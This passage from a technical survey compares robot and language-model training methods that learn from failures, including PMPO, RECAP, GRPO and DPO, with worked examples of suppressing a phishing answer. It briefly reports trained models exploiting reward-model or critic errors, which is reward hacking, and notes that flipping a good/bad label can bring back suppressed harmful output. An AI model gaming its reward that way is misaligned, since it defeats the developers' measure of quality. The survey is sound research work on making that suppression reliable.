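| Hitting table tennis balls | Kernel version of the same | No | 100 | Hit rate rose from 30% to 80% |
| Hitting a baseball off a stand | Natural actor-critic, a policy-gradient method | Yes | 200–300 | Hit the ball reliably |

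The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by trial count, so Kober and Peters' comparisons are more useful. In two simulated reaching tasks with ten parameters, they compared PoWER with an episodic version of reward-weighted regression and three gradient methods, over 20 runs each. PoWER learned fastest and finished slightly ahead. The natural actor-critic and an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline, both of which can push away from bad trials, reached a good solution more slowly. The episodic reward-weighted regression did worst.

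The methods that ranked first and last were therefore both positive-only. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the form of the noise, and PoWER also benefited from reusing its best trials. These results are good evidence that how a robot explores matters a great deal, but weak evidence about the sign of the weights, because no two methods differed only in that.

PoWER also beat the other four methods at swinging up the pendulum, both in simulation and on the physical arm, though the physical comparison had only three runs per method. For Ball-in-a-Cup on the physical arm, Kober and Peters report that every method that added fresh noise at each time step was too fragile. These included both policy gradients and reward-weighted regression, so their failures are evidence about the noise, not the sign of the weights.

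Kober and Peters dealt with unwanted behaviour through the reward. A ball that strikes the underside of the cup comes very close to it, so a reward based on distance alone would have been high for this failure. They gave a positive reward only if the ball passed the rim on its way down. In a simulated task where the robot lowers a ball into a cup, training often settled on hitting the cup from the side, until they measured the distance to three points on the cup instead of one. In both cases they knew what the bad behaviour looked like and could write a formula that gave it little or no reward.

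Researchers still use reward-weighted training for newer robot policies, including those that generate movements by gradually refining random noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) tested a reward-weighted method and a GRPO method on simulated vehicles, and both substantially improved on the flawed demonstrations they started from. *RoboFFT* (2026) uses reward-weighted regression as a simple baseline. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of *policy collapse*, where the policy over-optimises the reward and loses most of its variety. This risk is greatest when the policy keeps training on its own outputs. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

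### Neumann's two projections

Neumann (2011), in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, criticised this whole family of methods for producing "reward-attracted" policies. The methods fit a policy to reproduce everything that earned a high reward, but make too little use of the information in bad trials. Neumann proposed a "cost-averse" alternative that concentrates on avoiding bad trials while keeping as much variety as possible.

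Both approaches start from the same target, the reward-weighted distribution p that the E-step defines. A simple policy q usually cannot match p exactly, so the trainer has to choose how to measure the mismatch. Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, which gives two options:

- The *moment projection* minimises KL(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) over the target's movements. This is the same as maximising the weighted likelihood.
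- The *information projection* minimises KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p) over the policy's own movements.

The moment projection heavily penalises a policy that rarely makes a movement the target favours. Movements with zero probability under the target add nothing to the penalty, however often the policy makes them, and matter only because they use up probability that good movements need. The information projection instead heavily penalises a policy that often makes a movement nearly absent from the target, because log(q/p) is then large, but adds little penalty if the policy ignores some good movements.

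The difference between the two projections is clearest when the reward has two peaks. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle, and the target distribution has two equal clusters of movements, centred 2 metres to the left and 2 metres to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Passing within 1 metre of the centre earns very little reward. If the policy is a single Gaussian, the two projections fit it very differently.

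| Policy | Chance of passing within 1 m of the centre | KL(target‖policy) | KL(policy‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0 m, standard deviation 2.06 m (moment projection) | 37% | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Centre 2 m, standard deviation 0.5 m (information projection, approximately) | 2.3% | 15.3 | 0.69 |

The moment projection averages the two good solutions, so its most likely movement is straight at the obstacle. Only 2.3% of the target distribution's movements pass that close to the obstacle, but 37% of the fitted policy's do. No trial had a negative or misleading reward. The bad region gains probability because a single bell curve cannot cover both clusters of good solutions without also covering the space between them.

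Peters and Schaal had already encountered a version of this problem. Different joint commands can produce the same hand movement, and the average of two valid commands may be invalid. They divided the robot's range of positions and speeds into small regions in which averaging was safe, and fitted a separate controller for each.

Neumann compared the projections inside otherwise identical algorithms, so this is a cleaner test than the comparisons between PoWER and other methods. In the first experiment, a simulated cannon had to hit targets up to 10 metres away in varying wind. The policy chose the launch angle and speed, and several combinations could hit the same target. The final shots missed by an average of 0.08 metres with the information projection and 0.26 metres with the moment projection. The kernel version of reward-weighted regression learned about as fast as the moment projection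 but found worse solutions than the information projection. A policy-gradient method needed roughly 100,000 attempts, far more than any of the others, even though it could push away from bad shots.

The second experiment used a simulated two-jointed figure that had to stay upright for five seconds after a push of varying strength. Weak and strong pushes require completely different responses, so averaging the responses is risky. The information projection scored −51.2 and the moment projection −62.1, where zero is best. The score combines motor effort with a large penalty for falling, and a fall after four seconds loses 2,000 points. One such fall in about 180 pushes would account for the whole difference, but so would slightly less efficient movement. The averages can't show whether the cost-averse policy fell less often.

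Neumann also trained a four-jointed figure with the information projection alone. After 60,000 attempts, it could withstand almost all the pushes it had experienced. All these experiments were simulations. The results are medians over 20 runs, and one or two of those runs usually failed to find a good solution.

Cost aversion has its own difficulties. The information projection has no exact solution for most policies, so it needs a slow numerical search. One run of the balancing task took 10 hours in its full form and 90 minutes in a simplified one. The search may also settle on the worse of two peaks, though Neumann did not see this happen. Where a trial's weight is almost zero, the logarithm in KL(q‖p) approaches minus infinity, so Neumann replaced it with a fixed penalty: 10 for the cannon, 300 for the two-jointed figure and 100,000 for the four-jointed one. The trainer therefore still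 has to decide how strongly the policy should avoid the worst trials.

Two years later, Deisenroth and two co-authors, including Neumann, agreed that averaging over peaks can slow learning, but wrote that the information projection was "generally not the method of choice" because of the computation it requires. They added that the two projections differ less when the policy is more flexible. For example, a mixture of two Gaussians could place one on each side of the obstacle.

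The distinction also applies to methods for language models. The gradient of KL(q‖p) gives each sampled output a weight of log p − log q, which is negative whenever the policy makes the output more likely than the target does. The information projection's cost aversion therefore comes from a negative gradient, even though every reward weight in the target is positive. If the target is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(q‖p), so it is an information projection. Reward-weighted regression is a moment projection of the same target. The two methods agree if the policy can match the target exactly and training finds the match. Otherwise they make different errors, and the moment projection penalises probability left on bad outputs less.

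### What carries over to language models

None of these robot papers tested a language model, so any lesson for language models is an inference from how the methods work. Language models share only some of the advantages the robots had.

The policies that Kober and Peters trained for robot arms had between 6 and 217 parameters. A trainer could refit them exactly after each batch and could realistically keep about as many trials as there were parameters. A language model has billions of parameters and can't be refit exactly, so its trainers take small gradient steps and must choose a step size whether the weights are positive or negative. This removes one of the main practical reasons roboticists had for avoiding negative weights, although a penalty applied for too many steps can still do damage.

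The Gaussian shape of the policy also helped the robots. In the throwing example, slow throws nearly vanished because the curve moved away from them, and this would have happened even if the robot had never tried one. A language model's outputs don't lie on a line, so moving the model towards refusals isn't guaranteed to move it away from scams. However, Neumann's averaging problem is much less serious for language models than for Gaussian policies, because a language model can give high probability to two very different good answers without favouring a bad answer halfway between them. The complaint that weighted likelihood neglects bad experience still applies, since a harmful answer with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the update.

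Like the robots, language models start from demonstrations, but they have far more of them. The robots depended heavily on a good starting point. In a simulated task where the arm hit a hanging ball at a target, learning was reliable only if the first attempt missed by no more than about 50 centimetres. In Ball-in-a-Cup, the demonstration had to bring the ball above the rim to give the robot a useful reward to learn from. That single demonstration contained one nearly correct movement and little else, whereas a language model's training text contains both the behaviour developers want and much of what they want to suppress. A good starting point helps a model learn refusals, but the harmful alternatives can still be present.

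Another important difference is how well sampling finds failures. Small variations on one arm movement cover similar movements fairly well, and most of the failures that matter are near misses. The robot therefore encounters them often, and each one lowers the average reward for that kind of movement. For a language model, a harmful answer that is very rare, or that appears only after an unusual prompt, is not a near miss, and ordinary sampling would not turn it up.

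A reward model can give graded rewards to any answer from a language model, but these may not help as they do for robots. A ball that passes 5 centimetres from the cup deserves more credit than one that passes 20 centimetres away, because the robot's movement needs only a small correction. But partial credit for a well-written phishing email does not move the model towards refusing. Positive-only training is safer here if harmful answers get a weight of exactly zero, which requires a grader that recognises them.

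The robots also had an easier standard to meet. Their trainers measured average reward, and a table tennis robot that hit 80% of balls was a clear improvement. Even 100 catches in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. That rate is excellent for a game but far too high for a model that answers millions of requests, some from people looking for failures.

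## Finding out what robots gain from their failures

The robots that learned to catch balls and flip pancakes made no direct use of their worst trials. Yet robots fail often, especially early in training, and each failure shows a movement that goes wrong. Since 2024, researchers have tried penalising failed actions, training robots to imitate them with a label that marks them as bad, and training a second model on them.

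### Rewriting success as the absence of failure

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, extended EM policy search to bad examples. Their method, *PMPO*, starts from the same weighted likelihood as the classic methods. Each output of the reference model counts in proportion to its probability of success:

Σ π_ref(y) · p(success | y) · log π(y)

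Every output either succeeds or fails, so p(success | y) = 1 − p(failure | y). Substituting this splits the sum in two:

Σ π_ref(y) · log π(y) − Σ π_ref(y) · p(failure | y) · log π(y)

The first sum is largest when the policy copies the reference model, and it equals −KL(π_ref‖π) plus a constant. The second sum, with its minus sign, lowers the likelihood of failures. Dividing everything by F, the share of the reference model's outputs that fail, gives an objective that needs no examples of success:

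−E_failures[log π(y)] − β · KL(π_ref‖π), with β = 1/F

This KL term averages over the reference model's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the policy's own, so it works like imitation. Training on this objective means imitating everything the reference model does and then subtracting the failures.

The derivation only rearranges the original sum, so the best policy doesn't change. At β = 1/F, the penalty on a certain failure cancels the credit it gets from the imitation term, so its net weight is zero, as it would be in positive-only training. A failure gets a negative weight only if β is smaller than 1/F.

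In practice, PMPO uses one value of β for every prompt or situation, even though the failure rate varies. The earlier three-output model, with 60% refusals (G), 39% changes of subject (M) and 1% phishing emails (H), shows the effect. If only H counts as a failure, F is 1% and the exact β is 100. The table shows where training ends for different values of β, assuming each logit can change independently and the trainer takes small steps until the probabilities settle.

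| β | Net weights on G, M and H | Final G | Final M | Final H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.2, 0.78, −0.98 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 100 | 60, 39, 0 | 60.6% | 39.4% | 0% |
| 200 | 120, 78, 1 | 60.3% | 39.2% | 0.5% |

With β = 200, the pull towards the reference model is too strong, and half of the phishing emails remain. With β = 2, H disappears, but the balance between the two harmless answers shifts. A single β for all prompts therefore penalises failures most strongly where they are rare.

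With β = 0, the model collapses onto one answer. The penalty alone has no best solution, because the log-probability of H can fall forever. Each step also raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of those answers extends its lead. Here that answer is the refusal. If the change of subject had been more likely at the start, the model would have ended up always changing the subject. A robot's Gaussian policy would instead drift away from the failures without limit, as in the throwing example.

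Training on accepted examples alone does not need the KL term. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so a sum of them with positive weights has an upper limit, and the policy that best fits the accepted examples reaches it.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues confirmed this difference on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. For each situation the policy proposed four actions, and a *critic* (a network that predicts future reward) ranked them. The researchers treated the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected, and varied β from 0 to 2. Learning from rejected actions alone worked only when β was above about 1, while learning from accepted actions alone worked about equally well at every setting. Learning from both generally worked best with β above 0.5.

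The critic rejected half of all actions, so the exact β was 2, the value the researchers used in their main reject-only runs. On average, those runs gave no action a negative net weight. Their success shows that a list of failures and a reference model are enough to learn from, but it isn't evidence that giving an action a negative net weight helps. The runs that used both kinds of example, with β = 0.5, did give a negative net weight to any action the critic would reject more than three-quarters of the time.

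### Stacking blocks with mostly bad data

In the PMPO experiments, failures made the largest difference for a simulated robot arm that stacked coloured objects using camera images. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had a fixed dataset of 140,000 attempts from an earlier training run, many of them poor. They trained a critic on the whole dataset, then used it to label each action in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted (better than average for its situation) or rejected. They replaced the KL term with plain imitation of all 140,000 attempts.

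| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all 140,000 attempts | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Accepted actions plus imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions plus imitation | 77 |
| Accepted and rejected actions plus imitation | 93 |

Adding the accepted actions to imitation barely changed the reward, but adding a penalty on the rejected ones more than tripled it. The first 40,000 attempts contained few good actions, so the accepted actions alone provided few examples to learn from. Imitation had plenty of data but also copied the mistakes, and the penalty cancelled many of them.

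The researchers say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings. The experiment also left out an important comparison with positive-only training on the full dataset. The critic had seen all 140,000 attempts, so it could have labelled them all. A positive-only trainer could then have imitated either every accepted action or everything except the rejected actions. Either run would have shown how much of the gain came from the penalty and how much from no longer copying bad actions. Without such a run, the result is strong evidence that identifying failures in a mixed dataset helps, but weaker evidence that negative weights do.

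### The same method on a language model

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also used PMPO to fine-tune Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences ranked them. The trainer again accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two.

Learning from both accepted and rejected answers raised the model's reward faster than learning from either alone. PMPO did about as well as DPO, which needs paired examples. As on the control tasks, learning from rejected answers alone was stable only with a large enough β. For a language model, the trainer can compute the KL term exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position, so the term also helps keep the probabilities of unsampled tokens close to the reference model's. The researchers say that needing a good estimate of this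 term is a limitation of the method.

The version trained on both kinds of answer learned faster, but it was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training it picked up a bad habit that the reward model scored highly, and its results fell when GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model. Penalising bad answers depends on identifying them correctly, and a model trained with a more powerful update exploits errors in that judgement sooner. The experiment measured general answer quality, so it does not show how the probability of a rare harmful answer changed.

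### Labelling failures instead of penalising them

A trainer can also use failures without ever lowering their likelihood. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method called RECAP that the robotics company Physical Intelligence used to teach robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Training repeats these steps:

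1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A person may also take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A critic learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Failed attempts get a very low value.
3. The trainer compares the robot's progress after each action with the critic's prediction. If the action did better than a threshold for the task, it gets the text label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
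4. The policy learns to imitate every action in the dataset, good or bad, with the label as part of its input.

When the robot is deployed, its input always contains the positive label. The trainer randomly leaves the label out of some training examples, so the policy learns what actions in general look like, as well as good ones.

Every weight in this training is positive, even for failures. The suppression comes from Bayes' rule. If the policy learns its data perfectly, then

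π(a | good) = π(a) · p(good | a) / p(good)

This is the same target as the E-step of classic EM policy search, with the probability of a good label as the weight. In the three-output model, labelling G and M as good and H as bad gives G 60.6%, M 39.4% and H 0% under the good label, the same as PMPO with β = 100. In theory, filtering out failures, labelling them, and penalising them with an exact KL term all lead to the same policy.

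Weighted regression and training with labels use limited data differently. Amin and colleagues object that weighted regression discards or nearly ignores much of its data. When actions are labelled as good or bad, a failed attempt to fold a shirt can still teach the network how cloth moves and what the camera sees. The contrast between the labels may also help the network learn what makes an action good, though the formula does not guarantee this. If the label had little effect on the network's output, the network would reproduce the mixture of good and bad actions in its training data.

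The labels also allow the robot's operators to strengthen the suppression after training. They can sample from a distribution proportional to

π(a) · [π(a | good) / π(a)]^k

With k = 1, this is the policy under the good label. An action that earns the good label half as often as average becomes half as likely with k = 1. With k = 2, it becomes a quarter as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Amin and colleagues used k between 1.5 and 2.5 where this helped, and found that high values could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

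### How labelling compared with the alternatives

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of training on the same robot data. One was *advantage-weighted regression*, a positive-only method that weights each action by the exponential of its advantage. The other was a version of PPO, which gives bad actions negative weights. The robot had to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it within 200 seconds. The main measure was how many items the robot folded successfully per hour.

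RECAP folded far more items per hour than weighted regression or PPO, neither of which improved much on the policy the robot had before it began practising. Weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower movements. PPO was stable only with a tight constraint of 0.01 on each update, and it then performed poorly.

This result counts against both of the simpler approaches, but the comparison was not perfectly even. The researchers had already trained RECAP's starting model on labelled data from many tasks, while weighted regression and PPO started from a version trained without labels. But those two methods had a slight advantage because they trained on data collected by RECAP's own improving policies. PPO also had to use an approximate likelihood, because this kind of policy generates movements by refining random noise and has no simple formula for their probability.

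PPO had a further disadvantage because it is designed for data collected fresh during training. If a penalty then pushes the robot towards a new bad movement, the robot will soon make that movement, fail and receive a correction. With a fixed dataset, the policy can drift into movements that no example covers, so nothing corrects it. RECAP collects hundreds of attempts and then retrains on all of them, so it makes many updates between corrections. The block-stacking experiment shows that penalties can still work on fixed data when imitation keeps the policy close to that data.

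The full RECAP system, which combines labels, practice and human corrections, more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso task and the hardest laundry task. It also roughly halved the failure rates. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the hardest laundry one.

One experiment came especially close to suppressing a particular behaviour. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that made this mistake likely, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Labels can therefore remove most of a common fault quickly, but this fault was easy to find because it happened often.

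### Changing only the sign of the weights

The comparisons above change several things at once. In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on simulated robot arms. Their policies also refine random noise into movements, which a critic scores. The researchers kept the data and critic the same and changed how the policy learned from the scores. Four of their versions differ only in the weights.

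| Weight on better-than-average actions | Weight on worse-than-average actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Advantage, which is negative | Best overall |
| Advantage | Zero | Little change on two tasks, worse on the third |
| Exponential of advantage | Exponential of advantage, which is small but positive | Weaker than using zero for bad actions |
| Exponential of advantage | Zero | Better, but never fully reliable at hanging up a tool |

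Removing the negative weights made little difference when the robot had to fit a part onto a peg or hang a tool on a rack, but it hurt performance when two arms had to move an object together. Patil and colleagues explain that imitating the best actions is enough for the first two tasks, while the two-armed task requires the robot to abandon poor habits learned from its demonstrations. This is plausible, but only one of the three tasks supports it. The demonstrations for the peg task also came from people of mixed skill, so poor demonstrations alone do not explain the difference.

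The findings on exponential weights are more consistent. Weighted regression normally gives every bad action a small positive weight. Setting those weights to zero improved the results, which fits Kober and Peters' advice to discard most poor trials. A trainer can therefore get some of the benefit of a penalty without using negative weights.

The researchers also tested a more standard form of weighted regression, which applies the exponential weights to the ordinary imitation loss for this kind of policy. It failed on all three tasks. Because this version changed the loss as well as the weights, its failure is weak evidence about whether negative weights are necessary.

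With signed updates, the policy sometimes exploited errors in the critic, rushing through tasks and failing more often as a result. This was worse when the critic worked from camera images. One remedy was to train ten critics and give an action zero weight unless all ten agreed on whether it was better or worse than average. Another was to add ordinary imitation of successful attempts. Both made training more stable, and Patil and colleagues recommend the ten-critic version where stability matters most.

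### How negative a weight can safely be

*GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the penalty as well as its sign. Its method also trains policies that refine noise, and it weights each example by how far its value exceeds a baseline. Bad examples get negative weights, but never below a chosen floor. A floor of zero makes the method positive-only.

The first test was a simple problem with one adjustable number and two reward peaks, with training starting at the lower one. None of the three positive-only weightings reached the higher peak every time, and the one that grew linearly with the advantage always got stuck. When the weights could go as low as −0.3, the policy escaped. Once most of the policy's samples come from the lower peak, positive weights keep reinforcing that peak, while negative weights push the policy away from some of those samples, so it tries other values.

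Robots gain from their failures through exploration. The policy moves away from a mediocre solution and can find a better one by chance, which helps when a robot can try many movements and receive a reward for each. Suppressing a harmful answer is a different problem, because the developer may already have a good answer and only need to remove the bad one.

Small negative weights gave only marginal gains on simulated running and hopping tasks. The clearest results came from generating DNA sequences that a separate model predicts will make genes more active. The starting model scored 0.17 on this task.

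| Lowest weight allowed | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| 0 (positive-only) | 6.54 |
| −0.05 | 6.75 |
| −0.1 | 6.95 |
| −0.3 | 7.45 |
| −0.5 | 5.62 |

Positive-only training achieved most of the improvement. Squaring the positive weights raised its score to 6.77, about as much as a floor of −0.05 did. The best floor, −0.3, added considerably more, but at −0.5 the score fell below that of positive-only training and varied much more between runs. All these scores are a model's predictions, so some of the gains could come from exploiting that model.

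The reason for the sudden drop is similar to the one in the ball-throwing example. The fit divides by the sum of the weights, so when negative weights bring that sum close to zero, small changes in the data cause huge changes in the policy. PMPO's KL term keeps the sum positive by adding positive weight to the reference model's behaviour, while Ma and colleagues control it by limiting the negative weights.

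They also prove that the signed target's average reward is at least as high as the old policy's. But that target assigns negative probability to some actions, which no real policy can do. So the theorem explains why negative weights point in a useful direction but does not guarantee that the trained policy will improve.

### Steering away from failures while the robot acts

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) moved the penalty out of training. They gave a vision-language-action model two action generators that share one visual and language system. One generator learns only from successful attempts and the other only from failures. The failures come from running the robot's existing model, so nobody has to list possible mistakes in advance.

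Each generator learns by ordinary imitation. When the robot acts, it refines random noise into a movement over several steps. Each step moves the action towards the success generator's prediction and away from the failure generator's, and the size of this adjustment depends on how far apart the two predictions are. Zheng and colleagues report that their method succeeds more often than existing models on short and long tasks, including tasks unlike those in training.

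This avoids the instability of negative gradients, because no training step lowers a likelihood. It also means the model contains a working generator of failures. RECAP has a similar property, because its policy has learned to imitate bad actions under the negative label. That matters little for a robot folding laundry, since its owner has no reason to ask for a badly folded shirt. But developers have also trained language models on text labelled good or bad, and the person choosing the label for a language model may want the bad answer. Anyone who can change the label or switch off the steering can bring back the unwanted behaviour without further training.

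## Choosing a way to push a bad output down

The available data usually narrows the choice of penalty. A robot usually learns from its own recent failures, while a language model's developer can also get bad text from red-teamers or another model. Penalties also differ in how quickly they weaken as the bad output becomes rarer, which affects how rare training can make it.

### A grader and fresh samples

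REINFORCE with a baseline is the simplest penalty method. For N answers to one prompt, with rewards r_i and an average reward of r̄, it minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ (r_i − r̄) · log π(y_i)

The weight on each answer is its advantage, r_i − r̄. GRPO also divides it by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a request for a phishing email. A grader gives 1 to each of the six harmless answers and 0 to each of the two harmful ones. The average is 0.75 and σ is 0.433, so each harmless answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each harmful one −1.73. The weights sum to zero because there are three times as many harmless answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with rewards of 1 and 0 the whole update simplifies to

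g = σ · (s̄_harmless − s̄_harmful), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Here k of the G answers are harmless, and each s̄ is the average log-likelihood gradient of that kind of answer. If the six harmless answers are the same refusal and the two harmful ones the same email, the refusal's logit rises by 0.433 and the email's falls by 0.433, times the step size. The other logits don't change, because the terms that would move them cancel when the weights sum to zero. (The formula that Plyusov and colleagues give for unsampled outputs multiplies each reward by the output's probability, so its terms do not cancel.)

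The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its update is proportional to σ². The difference matters most when harmful answers are rare.

| Harmful answers in the group | GRPO weight on each harmful answer | Size of GRPO update | Size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 of 8 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 of 64 | −7.94 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
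| None | – | 0 | 0 |

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Dr. GRPO omits this division. When the share of harmful answers falls from half to one in 64, GRPO's update shrinks by a factor of 4 and Dr. GRPO's by a factor of 16. Some researchers remove the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard mathematics problems, but that extra weight is useful to a developer trying to suppress a rare harm.

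GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward. If the model writes a harmful answer 25% of the time, this happens in 10% of groups of eight. If it does so 1% of the time, this happens in 92%. Bay and Yearick estimate that it happens in 44% of groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems. They also calculate that when one answer in 20 differs from the rest, a group of eight gives on average only 54% of the update that a very large group would give. Reaching 95% takes 69 answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that trainers often draw many more samples per prompt for GRPO than for PPO.

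Trainers often reuse a batch for several updates, and *clipping* then limits the push. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For a token with advantage A, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. If A is negative, the gradient disappears once ρ falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a batch stops pushing on a bad token after its probability has fallen by a fifth. This is a weaker limit than it sounds, because it applies to each token separately. If all 100 tokens of a harmful answer become a fifth less likely, the answer as a whole becomes about five billion times less likely. Clipping also has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

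In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much clipping matters when the samples come from an older copy of the model. A small model learned school mathematics about equally well with GRPO and with a version that kept clipping but dropped the correction for outdated samples, while plain REINFORCE, which has no clipping, collapsed. Letting a token's probability fall by 60% or triple before clipping sped up learning without making it less stable, except when all the data came from the original model.

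They also give a small example of the effect of outdated data. Three actions earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the old policy chose them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58, and the three logits change in proportion to −0.17, +0.13 and +0.04. The worst action becomes less likely, as intended, but the policy settles on the second-best action because the old policy chose it so often.

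GRPO's original formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each token in a 50-token refusal therefore gets ten times as much weight as each token in a 500-token phishing email with an equal and opposite advantage. Harmful answers are often longer than refusals, so dividing by length weakens the penalty on each of their tokens.

These methods suit harms that a grader can recognise and that the model often produces, or can be made to produce often with attack prompts. The push against harmful answers weakens as they become rare in the samples, but fresh samples also show the trainer any new bad answers that replace them.

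### Pairs of a good and a bad answer

A group update is already a set of comparisons between pairs. Yao and colleagues derive it from a loss over pairs of answers, using the identity

Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇log π(y_i) = (1/N) Σ_{i<j} (r_i − r_j) · [∇log π(y_i) − ∇log π(y_j)]

Pairs with equal rewards drop out. The phishing example leaves 12 pairs, each of which raises a refusal and lowers an email.

DPO trains directly on such pairs and needs neither a grader nor fresh samples. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, and let R be the factor by which the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ have grown since the reference model:

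R = [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] / [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derive is then log(1 + R^−β), and each training step moves the model along

β/(1 + R^β) · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

The first gradient makes the preferred answer more likely, and the second makes the rejected one less likely. If the logits can change independently, the preferred answer's logit rises and the rejected answer's logit falls by the same amount.

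The factor in front limits the push. It starts at β/2 and falls to half of that when R^β = 3. With β = 0.5, this happens once the odds have grown 9-fold, but with β = 0.1 they must grow about 59,000-fold, so a smaller β lets DPO push the two answers much further apart. If annotators always choose the refusal, the loss has no minimum and the gap keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If they choose it 99% of the time, the loss is smallest at R^β = 99, which for β = 0.1 means the odds have grown about 10^20-fold. Rafailov and colleagues report that leaving out the factor can make a model's text degenerate.

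DPO's loss depends only on R, so it constrains the gap between the two answers but not the probability of either. The three results below have the same loss because R is 10 in each.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 2% | 0.02% | 97.98% | 0.585 |
| Both rise | 30% | 0.3% | 69.7% | 0.585 |
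| Both fall | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99.899% | 0.585 |

In the third row, the harmful answer has become three times as likely. In the last row, the refusal has lost nine-tenths of its probability to answers that do not appear in the loss, an effect called *likelihood displacement*. Both results can occur when answers share parameters, but not in a model with independent logits, where a DPO step always raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A falling DPO loss is therefore not evidence that a harmful answer has become less likely, and the trainer has to track the probability of each answer separately.

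The two halves of the update can also affect other prompts differently. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether each half, at various points in training, moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end. On prompts like those in training, most of the movement towards those answers came from the half that raises preferred answers. On related prompts from another dataset, the penalty half at first moved the model away from its final answers, but later in training moved it towards them. This suggests that stopping DPO early could lose some of the penalty's effect on new prompts. The models were small and the data concerned helpfulness, so the pattern may differ for harmful requests.

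DPO is a natural choice when the developer knows what the model should say instead. It works best if the pairs resemble the model's own writing. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers from the reference model or, if the pairs come from elsewhere, first fine-tuning the model on the preferred answers. Tajwar and colleagues found that penalties were especially useful when good answers were unlikely under the reference model, and that supervised training could be enough when they were already likely. The preferred answer in each pair should be harmless, because if both answers are harmful, DPO trains the model to give the milder one.

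### Bad examples alone

Sometimes a developer has harmful text but no good answers to pair with it. PMPO can learn from bad examples alone if its KL term is strong enough. The three losses below also need only bad examples, and they differ mainly in how the push changes as the bad output becomes less likely.

*Unlikelihood training* is the gentlest. For a bad token with probability p, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) uses the loss

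−log(1 − p)

A step lowers the token's logit by p and raises each other token's logit by p · π(v)/(1 − p). Since 1 − p is the probability of choosing anything else, this loss rewards every alternative at once. In a model that can only refuse or write the phishing email, 1 − p is the probability of refusing, so penalising the email this way is the same as rewarding the refusal. The loss can't fall below zero and is safe to apply for a long time, but it hardly affects a token that is already rare.

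The method was designed to reduce repetition, which was very common in language models of the time. In one model's most likely continuations, 44% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Penalising words that had already appeared in the training text reduced this to 28%, penalising repeats in the model's own continuations reduced it to 14%, and doing both reduced it to 6%. The penalty on the model's own continuations acted on mistakes the model actually made, which the training text could not supply.

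A trainer has to apply this loss to each token rather than to the whole answer. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the loss would push it down with a force about that small.

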